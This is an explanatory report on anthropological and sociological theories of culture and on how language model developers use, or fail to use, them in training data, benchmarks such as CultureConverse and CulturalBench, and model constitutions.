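# What anthropology and sociology say about culture, and how far language model developers have used it

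## Where culture enters a language model, and what counts as using social science

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them everyday questions about food, manners or family money, and a good answer often depends on where the person lives, who the relatives are and what the occasion is. Researchers who measure or try to improve how well language software handles these differences call their field cultural NLP. NLP stands for natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language.

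Anthropologists and sociologists had studied culture for generations before this field took shape. Many of them think of culture as something people do in particular situations, and doubt that a list of facts or values attached to a country captures much of it. Many tests and training sets for language models are such lists. This report therefore asks whether these lists miss what matters about culture and, separately, whether developers of language models have drawn on the fields that study it. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a company could employ anthropologists and still test its models with quizzes, and an engineer could build a good test without an anthropologist's help.

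### How developers make a model, with a wedding gift as the example

In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built thousands of simulated conversations between chatbots and users from ten parts of East and Southeast Asia. In one, an older man living on a small pension in Medan, Indonesia, has a nephew who is getting married in the Batak church (the Batak are an ethnic group from North Sumatra). He asks how much cash an uncle usually gives, and how to give less without offending relatives. In another, a young employee in Saigon asks roughly the same thing about a colleague's wedding the next day in Cho Lon, the city's old Chinese quarter. Both men need to know how much to give and how to hand over the envelope, but the uncle is an elder whose kin will notice what he gives, while the employee hardly knows the colleague.

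What a chatbot tells either of them depends on choices its developers made at several stages. Training starts with pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers take a network with random settings, feed it a very large body of text, and adjust the settings until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is not yet very useful for practical tasks. Culture enters at this stage through whatever people have written down. The model has sums in rupiah to draw on if Indonesians have discussed wedding envelopes online, but very little if families in Medan settle the matter in private conversations between sisters.

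The language of a question also affects which culture the answer reflects. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined which places were covered by the culturally marked documents in a public pretraining set. Among the Portuguese-language documents with an identifiable place, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. A wedding guest in Lisbon who asks for advice in Portuguese without naming a city may well get advice for São Paulo.

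Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on many requests paired with good answers. Whoever wrote those answers, or had another model write them, had a view of what good advice looks like, such as whether to name a sum straight away or first ask what the rest of the family is giving.

Developers often use comparisons next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains a procedure in which annotators (people whom developers pay or recruit to label, rate or write data) compare answers and choose the more helpful or accurate one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. (A more recent method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and uses the comparisons directly.) Suppose one draft tells the uncle to give 250,000 rupiah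 and not to worry, while another tells him to ask his older sister what the family expects. An annotator who sees a gift as a private matter between giver and couple will probably pick the first answer, while one who sees it as coming from a whole branch of the family may pick the second. Developers often leave this stage out for tasks where a program can check the outcome, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). No program can check an answer about a wedding envelope, so the choice depends on an annotator's taste.

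Some developers also write a document describing how the model should behave and train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls the document for its model Claude a constitution. It released a rewritten version in January 2026, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Claude uses the text to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as "culturally savvy".

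One document may not be able to do that. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire given to samples of people in many countries, and rewrote each as a request for advice. He sent them to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Opening the request with a line such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria", or from any of the eleven other countries he tried, changed the tone of the advice somewhat but not the values behind it. This does not show that the constitution is the cause. Both models in the study had gone through constitutional training, so he had no model without it for comparison, and the pretraining text could have produced the same pattern.

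Sahu and colleagues also tried to measure how much cultural content the data for each stage of training contains. They had a language model tag 5.6 million items from public datasets. About 65% of the pretraining documents had an explicit cultural marker, compared with 12% of the instruction data, 18% of the preference data and under 1% of the data for training step-by-step reasoning. Much of the drop comes from differences in subject matter, since mathematics alone made up about two fifths of the instruction data they tagged.

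These figures are rough. The pretraining sample heavily overrepresented small languages compared with the web, and the human annotators who checked a subset often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The fall from 65% to under 1% is probably too large for these problems to explain. A more serious limitation is that the team tagged only users' messages in the post-training data, not the answers, so the figures would miss a brisk American tone in a reply about spreadsheets.

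### Tests, and what they stand in for

Developers test a model during training and again before release, largely with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Many benchmarks are static datasets, meaning fixed collections of questions, facts or judgements gathered once and reused without the situation they came from. In a sample item from the gifts topic of *CulturalBench* (2024), the model must choose which of several things would be a very bad gift for a Russian friend. The correct answer is the same whoever the friend is. Testing also brings culture into the model, because developers use the scores to choose between versions and decide what to fix.

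Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they measure stand-ins, which Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, call proxies for culture. Some proxies are groups of people, sorted by nationality, language or religion. Others are topics, such as food or etiquette. The CulturalBench item combines both kinds, Russia and the etiquette of gifts. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this strategy is sensible, provided researchers say which part of culture their data covers. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, are more critical. They object that quiz-style tests treat culture as isolated trivia, and add that supposedly neutral tests are also full of cultural assumptions.

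CultureConverse tries to test chatbots through conversations rather than quizzes. The chatbot sees only the conversation and has to work out the user's circumstances over several turns. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes the user's messages and marks the result against rules that the chatbot cannot see. The uncle in Medan at first got plausible advice to give 200,000 to 300,000 rupiah in a neat sealed envelope with a written blessing. When he asked for a backup plan, the chatbot suggested, among other things, that a trusted sibling or cousin could discreetly add some money to make the total look larger. It got the lowest possible mark for harmlessness for this, because one of the hidden rules forbade advice to lie about the amount.

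The hidden rules cannot settle whether the relatives in the uncle's case would call it a lie or see it as something expected of cousins. That takes expert judgement, and Tan and colleagues generated the rules automatically, with the help of Wikipedia passages and a collection of 962 notes on taboos. To check the marking, they had 42 annotators, matched to the regions, score 1,250 conversations on five-point scales. GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of the human average 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues consider that adequate for comparing models in bulk, but not a replacement for expert judgement on what is culturally true.

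### What anthropologists and sociologists study

Anthropology is the study of human beings and their ways of life. Cultural anthropologists, whose work is most relevant here, study how people in a given place live and what those people take their own actions to mean. Their characteristic method is ethnography, in which researchers observe people's everyday life and take part in it over a long period. Sociologists study how societies work, from families and workplaces to social classes and religions. They use questionnaires and official statistics more often than anthropologists do, though plenty of sociologists do ethnography and some anthropologists run surveys.

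A sociologist studying wedding gifts in Medan might ask two thousand households what they gave at the last wedding, to whom, and what their income was. An ethnographer might spend a wedding season there, help carry the chairs, and notice who opens the envelopes and who still remembers the sums from ten years ago. The survey would give a believable range for the uncle's gift, while the ethnographer would have a better idea of what happens to a man who gives less.

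Even asking people to describe their own habits brings up things that a quiz question, such as which object brings bad luck, would miss. For *Understanding Digital Gifting Through Messengers Across Cultures* (2025), researchers talked to university students in South Korea, China and Japan. Japanese participants often said that a gift's presentation could matter as much as the gift. In China, the importance of gifts in formal relationships seemed to discourage people from exchanging them in private ones.

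### Four degrees of use

"Drawing on social science" can mean anything from citing it in a footnote to giving social scientists a say in decisions. This section separates four degrees of use, because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

- Citing a work. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMine*, a survey of more than 375 cultural NLP papers, begin with a reference to the anthropologist and linguist Edward Sapir on how language and culture shape each other. They then derive their categories from the NLP papers themselves.
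- Borrowing a concept. Sahu and colleagues sorted their data with a scheme, informed by anthropology, that separates culture as knowledge, preference, social dynamics and bias. Here the borrowed idea determined what they counted.
- Borrowing a method. Pourdavood used a social science questionnaire to compare a model with people in 90 countries. A team that spent months watching families use a chatbot at home would be borrowing a method too, a much slower one.
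- Giving social scientists a share in design decisions. They would help decide what data to collect, what counts as a good answer and whether a model is ready. A local expert who only rates finished answers on somebody else's scale has no such share.

Each step down the list generally requires a developer to spend more time or give up more control, but it does not necessarily produce better results. Giving a model a value survey is a fuller use of social science than citing an ethnographer in the introduction, yet many anthropologists object to attaching survey answers to countries. Some uses are also harder for outsiders to see. Anyone can count citations, but there may be no public record of an argument that an anthropologist won in a design meeting.

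### University papers and company models

Much of the public evidence comes from academic papers because academics publish their datasets and list what they have read. The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish far less about how they work. In June 2026 Anthropic released a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It summarizes the training data as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its paragraph on crowd workers mentions choosing between answers as one of their tasks but does not name their countries. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. Lack of disclosure also meant that Sahu and colleagues could study only public datasets, and they say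 this limits what they can conclude about closed models.

Even if a thousand NLP papers ignore anthropology, the teams at OpenAI or Google may not. Nor does a paper from a university in Singapore that is well informed about anthropology show that any company changed a model because of it. Academics and companies work under different pressures. An academic needs a result that reviewers will accept, often on a small budget, and a static dataset is cheap to build and easy to compare. A company has paying users who complain, and it can hire anyone it likes without disclosing it.

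The groups overlap, though. *The Culture Funnel* comes entirely from researchers at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company that sells language models. A Microsoft researcher helped write the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues, and Microsoft Research Asia contributed authors and money to CultureConverse. Companies also use outside tests. Anthropic's system card, for example, reports results on MILU and INCLUDE, two multilingual benchmarks that outside researchers built. A flaw in a benchmark therefore matters to any company that relies on it, whoever found the flaw. But what academics read and cite doesn't show whether a company's staff read the same things. The evidence for that has to come from whom the company hires, what it publishes and what people who worked there report.

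## Culture as something people do in context

Anthropology offers developers too many definitions of culture. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) counted eleven in one chapter of an introduction to anthropology that he considered among the better ones. They included learned behaviour, a way of thinking and a storehouse of pooled learning. Critics of quizzes that test language models on culture usually rely on the narrower idea that culture is something people do in particular situations. Anthropologists and sociologists developed that idea over about a century and still disagree about parts of it.

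### Boas and the rattles

In the 1880s many anthropologists ranked peoples on a single scale from savagery to civilisation. At the US National Museum in Washington, the curator Otis Mason grouped objects by type, regardless of who had made them, to show how each invention had developed. Franz Boas, a German who went on to found academic anthropology in the United States, objected in the journal *Science* in 1887. He argued that objects that look alike may have different origins. One people might shake a rattle to drive off spirits, and another because children enjoy the noise. A case of rattles doesn't show this difference, so Boas wanted curators to display each object with other belongings of the people who made it.

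*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) credits Boas with rejecting both the ranking of cultures on a ladder and the habit of describing a culture as a list of traits. He certainly rejected the ladder, but the history of lists is more mixed. The paper cites a 1911 work by Boas for this claim, then later cites the same work in connection with early trait-list anthropology. In the 1930s Alfred Kroeber, one of Boas's first students, created something rather like a culture benchmark when he sent fieldworkers across western North America with long checklists of customs to mark as present or absent in each Native American group.

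Boas's principle that scholars should understand each people on its own terms also left his successors a problem, because it assumes that there are separate peoples, each with its own terms. Anthropologists took a long time to question this assumption.

### The wink, the twitch and the stolen sheep

Geertz took his best-known example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each quickly shut their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but only the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know and without the rest of the group knowing.

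A third boy then parodies the wink by contracting his own eyelid in an exaggerated way, and his friends laugh. If he doubts his talent, he may rehearse at home in front of a mirror. The first winker may have had no secret to share and only wanted the others to suspect a plot. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description of the boy at the mirror would be that he is practising a parody of a friend who faked a wink to make people suspect a plot.

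A description is thick when it includes what the movement means to the boys and the shared code that makes that meaning possible. People often use "thick description" to mean any detailed description, but filming the eyelid at a thousand frames a second would add detail without making the description thicker. In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder makes a similar complaint about value alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to act on human values. In her view, it assumes that values can be inferred from observable behaviour, and so misses the context that gives the behaviour its meaning.

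Geertz admitted that his winking example might seem artificial, so he added a story from his field notes. In 1912, soon after French troops reached the highlands of central Morocco, Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen had a trade pact with a tribal sheikh, which by custom entitled him to four or five times the value of his stolen goods. The French had banned such pacts, but an officer told him he could try to collect at his own risk. Cohen, the sheikh and a small armed party went into rebel country and drove off the flock of the robbers' tribe. Armed riders from the tribe chased them, but decided to talk when they saw who the thieves were. The two sides agreed that Cohen would get five hundred sheep, and he picked out the best. When he came home with them, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep.

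The sheikh and the robbers' tribe both understood the theft as a way of pressing a claim. The French saw a man leaving enemy territory with a suspiciously large flock of sheep. A complete handbook of Berber trade custom would have explained why Cohen had five hundred sheep, but not why the French imprisoned him. The custom also did not make these events happen. As Geertz puts it, "code does not determine conduct". Cohen could have dropped the claim, the tribe could have fought instead of talking, and more tactful French officers could have let him go.

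Geertz was arguing against a school of anthropologists who wanted to describe a culture by writing out the rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. One of them, Ward Goodenough, had defined a society's culture as "whatever it is one has to know or believe" to behave acceptably to its members. Geertz replied that knowing how to do something is different from doing it. He pointed out that nobody thinks a Beethoven quartet is the same as its score or the skill of the four players. He listed several ways in which scholars avoid interpreting culture, including "turning it into traits and counting it". He was also unimpressed by the idea that computer engineering would let anyone "understand men without knowing them".

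Goodenough's definition, however, describes rather well what a chatbot developer wants. The uncle in Medan who asked about a wedding envelope wanted to behave acceptably, not to interpret gifts. An adviser needs knowledge to help him do that, whether or not that knowledge is the same thing as culture. The example of the wink is a bigger problem for the handbook than the example of the quartet, because people have to work out what is happening before they can apply a rule. They have to tell a wink from a twitch, or judge whether "you must come to dinner" is an invitation or a way of saying goodbye.

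Geertz admitted that his approach gives readers no agreed way to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. He complained that interpretive scholars tend to treat their readings as self-validating, which he thought unacceptable in a science. He didn't accept coherence as proof either, saying that nothing is as coherent as a swindler's story. His own standard was whether an account sorts winks from twitches and brings the reader into touch with the lives of strangers. A thoughtful reader can apply that standard to a book, but it would be much harder to turn it into a score for comparing models.

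### The trouble with "a culture"

During the 1980s some anthropologists began to ask who had written their field's descriptions of other peoples, and on what authority. *Writing Culture*, a 1986 collection of essays edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, is their best-known statement. It raises the question, among others, of who has the right to challenge an "objective" description of a culture. Clifford called ethnographies partial truths. In his introduction he tells of a Cree hunter who came to a Montreal court to testify about a hydroelectric scheme on his hunting lands. Asked to swear to tell the truth, the hunter hesitated and said he could only tell what he knew.

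An ethnography likewise records what particular people told one visitor in a particular year. On this point the contributors followed Geertz, who had already described anthropological writings as fictions, in the old sense of things somebody has made. Somebody also made each row in a cultural dataset, but the row seldom shows who that was or whom they talked to.

The obvious remedy was to let the people in the books speak for themselves. In *Writing culture*, a later critique of the movement, Mutman doubts that this solves much. He argues that writers who do this still demand that other people speak up for an outsider's benefit, and never ask whether the outsider can really gain access to their world.

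Abu-Lughod (2012), in *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish version of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", starts from two groups missing from the 1986 collection, feminist anthropologists and "halfies". She borrowed the second term for people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, schooling abroad or parentage. An anthropologist who partly belongs to the community she studies can't easily treat it as "them". This led Abu-Lughod to distrust the concept of culture itself. Culture has one great advantage over the older concept of race, because people learn it and can change it, but she thinks that in practice, like race, it makes differences between groups look fixed and obvious. Sheedy (2023), in *Lila Abu-Lughod*, quotes the original English, in which culture is "the essential tool for making other".

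Lila Abu-Lughod proposed three ways to write against culture. Anthropologists could study what people do and say without assuming it all fits together. They could trace the connections between a community and the rest of the world, including whatever brought the anthropologist there. And they could write about particular people, with names and histories, instead of making general statements about "the Bedouin".

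Abu-Lughod's fieldwork with a Bedouin community in Egypt gave her a reason to distrust statements that begin "Bedouin believe". The people she knew had two ways of talking about their relationships, one based on honour and modesty and the other a poetry of vulnerability and attachment. These contradict each other, yet the same individuals used both, in different contexts. They might also attribute a fatal accident to stupidity, something a relative had done, the evil eye, fate or the will of God. Men tended to speak about death with religious acceptance and women with ritual lament, and Abu-Lughod thinks this contrast helped to justify men's power over women. Her fieldwork shows that a statement about what Bedouin believe can be true of people in one context and false of the same people in another, even if they haven't changed their minds. It cannot show how common such contradictions are,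 because it is one ethnographer's account of one community.

Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, dispute the assumption that each culture belongs to a place. School maps give each country its own colour, which makes it easy to assume that Thailand contains Thai culture and France contains the French. Gupta and Ferguson ask what culture farm workers have if they spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States. They also quote a young white reggae fan from Balsall Heath in Birmingham. He is half Scottish and half Irish, grew up among Pakistani, African and Caribbean neighbours, and can't say what he belongs to except the neighbourhood.

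Gupta and Ferguson don't think finer categories, such as dividing Britain into regions and adding an entry for British Pakistanis, would meet the objection. In their view, talk of "subcultures" and "multiculturalism" still treats cultures as separate and merely puts more of them inside one border. They want researchers to ask how the differences came about.

Gupta and Ferguson's main example is *Nisa*, Marjorie Shostak's life story of a !Kung woman in Botswana. Shostak presented the !Kung as one of the last traditional hunting and gathering societies, isolated in the Kalahari desert until the twentieth century. Gupta and Ferguson contrast this with the work of Edwin Wilmsen, who argued that the !Kung had dealt with their neighbours for as long as there is evidence, and had often kept cattle. He argued that they looked isolated because they had become the poorest class in a regional economy.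 Other Kalahari specialists, including Richard Lee, disputed this history. But if Wilmsen is even partly right, a dataset entry reading "the !Kung live by hunting and gathering" would record the result of dispossession as a tradition.

Abu-Lughod (2025), in *From the Politics of Representation to the Ethics of Decolonization*, writes that anthropologists have since shifted from debating how researchers portray people to debating how they treat them: who chose the questions, who owns the answers and who benefits.

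### Performers, habits and tools

Sociologists came to similar conclusions, mostly by studying how people interact in everyday life. Erving Goffman, a Canadian sociologist, did so well before Geertz. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), he compared social life to theatre. People play a part in front of an audience and relax backstage, as waiters do in the kitchen.

Goffman, who had done fieldwork in the Shetland islands north of Scotland, gives the example of a small farmer's wife serving local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. He says politely how much he likes them, and she smiles politely back, but she also watches how fast he lifts his fork and how eagerly he chews to find out whether he means it. Because both know that guests are expected to praise a host's cooking, she learns little from his words.

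The same words can also mean different things in different groups. In *Culture in Interaction*, Eliasoph and Lichterman (2003) criticize sociologists for often describing culture as a set of common vocabularies, symbols or codes without examining how groups use them in everyday settings. They argue from their own ethnographic work that each group has a habitual style, a sense of what being a member involves, and that this style affects what the common vocabulary means when members use it.

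The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the concept of habitus to explain how people know what to do without explicit rules. Habitus is a set of dispositions that people pick up through years of practice and seldom put into words. He developed the idea from fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people in Algeria. When a Kabyle man receives a gift, he has to wait a while and then give something different in return. An immediate return looks like a wish to be rid of the debt, and handing back the identical object amounts to refusing the gift. Too long a delay is also an insult. No formula gives the right interval, but a man with a good sense of honour can judge it. Swidler (1986), in *Culture in Action*, quotes Bourdieu's description of that sense as a disposition "inscribed in the body schema". This disposition lets people respond in countless new ways that others will recognise as honourable.

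The American sociologist Ann Swidler disagreed with the many sociologists who explained behaviour by values, arguing that people learn from their culture what to want and then pursue it. She considered a long dispute over why poor Americans often stay poor. Some scholars said that poor people held different values, but in repeated surveys young people from poor families said they valued education and meant to go to college, much as richer ones did. Swidler suggests that a young man from a slum, if asked why he doesn't pursue a middle-class career, might well answer "Who, me?" He may want the life but lack the manner of speaking, the contacts, and the feel for how an interview is going.

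Ann Swidler described culture as a tool kit of habits, skills, stories and styles. People combine these into "strategies of action", her term for general ways of organising a life, such as relying on relatives or selling one's skills on a market. Someone who has the tools for one strategy tends to stick with it, even when their goals change. If she is right, two groups could give identical answers to a questionnaire about values and still live very differently.

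Swidler added that the influence of culture depends on how settled life is. In settled periods, culture gives people resources for building many different courses of action. In unsettled periods, such as a revolution or a religious revival, explicit ideologies govern action directly, though which ideologies last depends on circumstances. A recent convert can often explain exactly why she won't eat pork, while someone who grew up with the rule may never have needed a reason. People's stated principles therefore seem to be a better guide to their conduct in upheavals than in ordinary times.

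### What people can state and what they can only do

Later sociologists used psychology to explain how people could hold such a mixed set of cultural tools. DiMaggio's review article "Culture and Cognition" (1997) drew on research into memory and thinking to argue that people store many cultural fragments without fitting them into a system. Much everyday thought relies on schemas, mental outlines that fill in what a person has not been told. For example, most people who hear the word "restaurant" assume there is a menu and a bill. Different surroundings bring up different schemas, so a person can hold inconsistent ones for years without noticing. People think more slowly and deliberately when something catches their attention, when they care about the outcome, or when the usual schema fails.

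In a 2017 paper in the *American Sociological Review*, Omar Lizardo distinguished two kinds of culture that a person can have. Declarative culture is what someone can state, such as a proverb, a rule or an opinion. People can learn it from a few exposures, mostly through language. Nondeclarative culture is what someone can do or feel without being able to explain it, and it takes long repetition to acquire. For example, a foreign student can quickly learn that guests should bow, but may need years before the bow looks right.

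Lizardo's main point was that researchers should not assume that people's stated beliefs match their habits. The two may match, or they may have little to do with each other. An interviewer who asks only about beliefs could miss most of what guides a person's behaviour, even if the answers are honest.

### Where the theorists part company

Geertz and Swidler define culture similarly but use the concept for different purposes. Geertz wrote that culture is a context in which an observer can make sense of events, "not a power" that causes them. Swidler thought this demanded too little of sociologists. She wanted to know what culture makes people do, and her tool kit is a theory of causes. A reader might therefore judge Geertz's account of Cohen by whether it makes the French officers' actions understandable, whereas Swidler's claims could turn out to be false if people with the same skills and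 habits behaved no more alike than other people.

They also differ over where culture is. Geertz insisted that it is public, like a wink, and not in anyone's head. DiMaggio and Lizardo place much of it in people's memories and trained bodies. *Revisiting Swidler, Again* (2012) extends this view, using brain science and a theory of the self to resolve apparent contradictions in Swidler's account. Geertz would probably have called this Goodenough's mistake. A compromise seems possible, since a wink requires both a public code and someone who has learned it, and Lizardo distinguishes public culture from the culture that individuals carry.

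Swidler disagrees with Bourdieu, mostly in her footnotes. She admired his attack on the idea that culture consists of rules, but she read him as treating cultural patterns as a structure against which individuals work out particular moves, such as a good marriage for a son. For Swidler, a strategy is the larger plan of life in which such a marriage makes sense. Her image of culture as a tool kit also suggests that people can switch tools, which is harder to imagine with a habit that has become part of someone's posture.

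Anthropologists have disagreed about whether to keep the word "culture". Geertz wanted to narrow the concept so that it would survive. Abu-Lughod wanted to write against it, though she built on his idea that ethnographers construct the accounts they write. Gupta and Ferguson thought the critics around Clifford and Marcus had not gone far enough, because experiments with including many voices in a text still started from a world split into "our" society and other people's.

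None of these disputes implies that people in a country have nothing in common, and many social scientists still measure shared values with surveys.

### Four claims and a plate of rice

People who say that culture is "dynamic" or "contextual" often treat four separate claims as one: that culture varies by situation, varies within groups, changes over time, and is partly left unspoken. Some of these claims can be true where others are false. For example, the rules for saluting depend on who meets whom, and where, but an army can teach every soldier the same rules from a printed manual. Each claim also implies a different fault in a fixed question with a fixed answer, and some of these faults are much easier to fix than others.

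A test about Iran might include a question on what a dinner guest should do first when the host offers more rice, with "refuse politely" marked as the correct answer. That answer reflects a real custom. Iranians use the word *taarof* for courtesies in which, among other things, a guest declines and the host insists, sometimes several times.

A woman in Tehran might refuse rice twice at her fiancé's parents' table and accept the third offer. At her sister's, she might serve herself, and if she refused, her sister might ask what was wrong. Saying "no, thank you" is good manners in the first house and close to a complaint in the second. A test question about whether to accept the rice leaves out the relationship, the occasion and how many times the host has offered. The question's author could add these details, but with four kinds of host, three occasions and three rounds of offering, one question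 becomes 36. Even then, the test would supply details that real users often leave out, so it would not show whether a model can identify which details it needs from the user.

Variation between members of a group is easy to confuse with variation in what one person does on different occasions. Suppose that researchers put the original question to 1,000 Iranians and 600 choose polite refusal. An answer key based on the majority marks the other 400 as wrong. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by publishing the full spread of answers, but that spread has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 600 people always refuse and 400 never do, or perhaps all 1,000 refuse on six occasions out of ten and each answered with whichever occasion came to mind. A visitor would need to know about the host in the first case and about the occasion in the second, and the percentages can't show which case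 it is. To find out, researchers would have to ask each person about several occasions or stay long enough to see the same people in different company, as Abu-Lughod did when she identified two ways of talking.

The label "Iran" is also a problem. Gupta and Ferguson mention that exiles in Los Angeles recreated something of Tehran as it was before the 1979 revolution. A family there may keep table manners that cousins in Tehran have dropped, or drop ones the cousins have kept. Sorting items by country leaves no place for that family, and adding a row for "Iranian Americans" would raise the same question of who belongs in it.

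Failing to account for change over time is probably the easiest fault to fix, at least in part. In 2019, a neighbour who turned down a shared dish might have given offence, but in spring 2020, with Covid spreading, she might have been showing consideration. A fixed item keeps counting the old answer as correct until somebody notices, so its authors should date it and ask again every few years. Repeating the question won't show why an answer changed or whether people are still arguing about it. For example, when a daughter says she would rather people just said what they wanted, she may think of it as honesty while her parents hear rudeness. Two surveys ten years apart could show only how that disagreement turned out.

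Adding more questions to a test is least likely to help with what people leave unspoken. An Iranian helping to write the test can state that guests should refuse food at first. She may find it much harder to explain how she tells a refusal that invites another offer from one that means the guest is full. She might notice the speed of the reply, a hand held over the plate, or a glance at the dish. She learned to read these signs over many years of dinners, and such knowledge is what Lizardo means by nondeclarative culture. However many questions people write, they can't include what they can't put into words. Researchers could film meals, or attend many of them, and then ask the guests what they had meant. A chatbot that answers in text could not teach anyone the right tone of voice, but it could warn a visitor that the host will be listening for it.

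## The case within social science for measuring shared culture

To find out how common Abu-Lughod's two ways of talking are, researchers would have to ask people in many communities the same questions. Sociologists, political scientists, psychologists and some anthropologists do this kind of work. Most of them would accept that a dinner guest in Tehran adjusts her manners to her host, but they think she may still share a good deal with other Iranians, and that researchers have to measure how much.

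### A map of the world's values

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and is repeated roughly every five years. Teams in each country interview a sample of adults, usually at least 1,000, using translations of one questionnaire. They ask, for example, how important God is in the person's life, whether most people can be trusted, and which qualities children should learn at home.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to draw a map of the world's cultures. They calculated each country's average on ten measures from the survey, then applied factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scales behind many answers that rise and fall together. Two scales accounted for about 70% of the differences between countries. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects answers about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and respect for authority.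 The other runs from survival to self-expression and reflects answers about trust, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, and whether economic security matters more than having a say.

Each country is a point on the map. Japan is very secular but only moderate on self-expression, while the United States is high on self-expression and unusually traditional for a rich country. Inglehart and Welzel drew the borders around groups such as "Protestant Europe" themselves, considering religious and colonial history as well as the scores.

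In a 2000 paper with Wayne Baker, Inglehart had already made a good argument for treating countries as units. They found that German Catholics resembled German Protestants more than they resembled Catholics elsewhere, which suggested that country mattered more than church. Inglehart and Baker concluded that religious traditions had shaped national cultures, which schools and mass media then passed on to everyone in the country.

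The averages are comparable only if people in different countries understand a question in the same way. In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Welzel found that, when asked about trusting "most people", respondents in countries with a Confucian tradition tended to have a narrower circle in mind than respondents in rich Western countries. This made some of the Confucian countries look more trusting of strangers than they were.

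### Hofstede and the IBM questionnaires

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from surveys that IBM gave its staff around the world about their work between 1967 and 1973. He reasoned that because everyone worked for one company, often in similar jobs, differences between countries' average answers should come mostly from nationality.

Hofstede found four dimensions of culture. Power distance is how far people with little power accept inequality as normal, and he calculated it from three questions, including one about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers. The others were individualism, masculinity (valuing competition and success over care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance, or how nervous unclear situations make people. According to *Sucking stones*, a critical article on cross-cultural management research,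 the database now covers 76 countries and six dimensions. The article quotes Hofstede's explanation that a dimension groups things that occur together "regardless of whether there seems to be a logical necessity" for them to do so.

Brendan McSweeney attacked Hofstede's work in the journal *Human Relations* in 2002. Some of the samples were tiny, with 37 IBM employees in Pakistan in the first survey and 70 in the second. He also doubted that nationality was the only difference between employees in different countries, since a job at IBM may have been ordinary in one country and a mark of privilege in another. Staff filled in the forms at work, knowing that managers would use the results. McSweeney also argued that Hofstede had assumed from the start that each nation has a culture, and then attributed whatever differences he found to it.

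Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations and had not tried to describe any nation as a whole, so equivalent samples were enough. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne, he had given some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations. They all answered in English and the main country differences reappeared, so translation was unlikely to have caused them. Above all, he pointed to the more than 400 significant correlations he had counted by 2001 between his scores and outside measures, such as income inequality and the share of rich countries' budgets spent on foreign aid. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board for new students, meaning that culture is a construct that researchers should keep only while it helps to explain and predict behaviour.

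By that standard the record is mixed. In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) found no predictive power in a case that Hofstede had used in several publications to demonstrate it. A count of 400 successes is also hard to judge without a count of failures, and Hofstede acknowledged that different replications confirm different dimensions. Still, chance and translation errors are unlikely to explain country differences that recur among managers, airline pilots and civil servants.

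### What a passport says about a person

A real difference between two national averages may reveal very little about any one person. According to Hofstede's own book, nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variation in people's answers. For individualism, the most studied dimension, McSweeney (2013) cites a review that puts the figure at 1.2%.

If scores in two countries follow bell curves of equal width and nationality explains 4.2% of the variance, the countries' averages are about 0.42 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). When one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. Yet a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people in each country will easily detect the gap, which is about nine times the standard error.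 The same survey can therefore establish a difference between two nations and be almost useless for guessing what a particular chatbot user thinks. Hofstede insisted that his scores apply only to nations. Researchers use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a group's average as a fact about its members.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. Each of their data points was the average for a group of respondents, such as students or managers, which removed much of the variation between individuals. This probably helps explain why country accounts for about 20% of the variation in their data but only 4.2% in Hofstede's.

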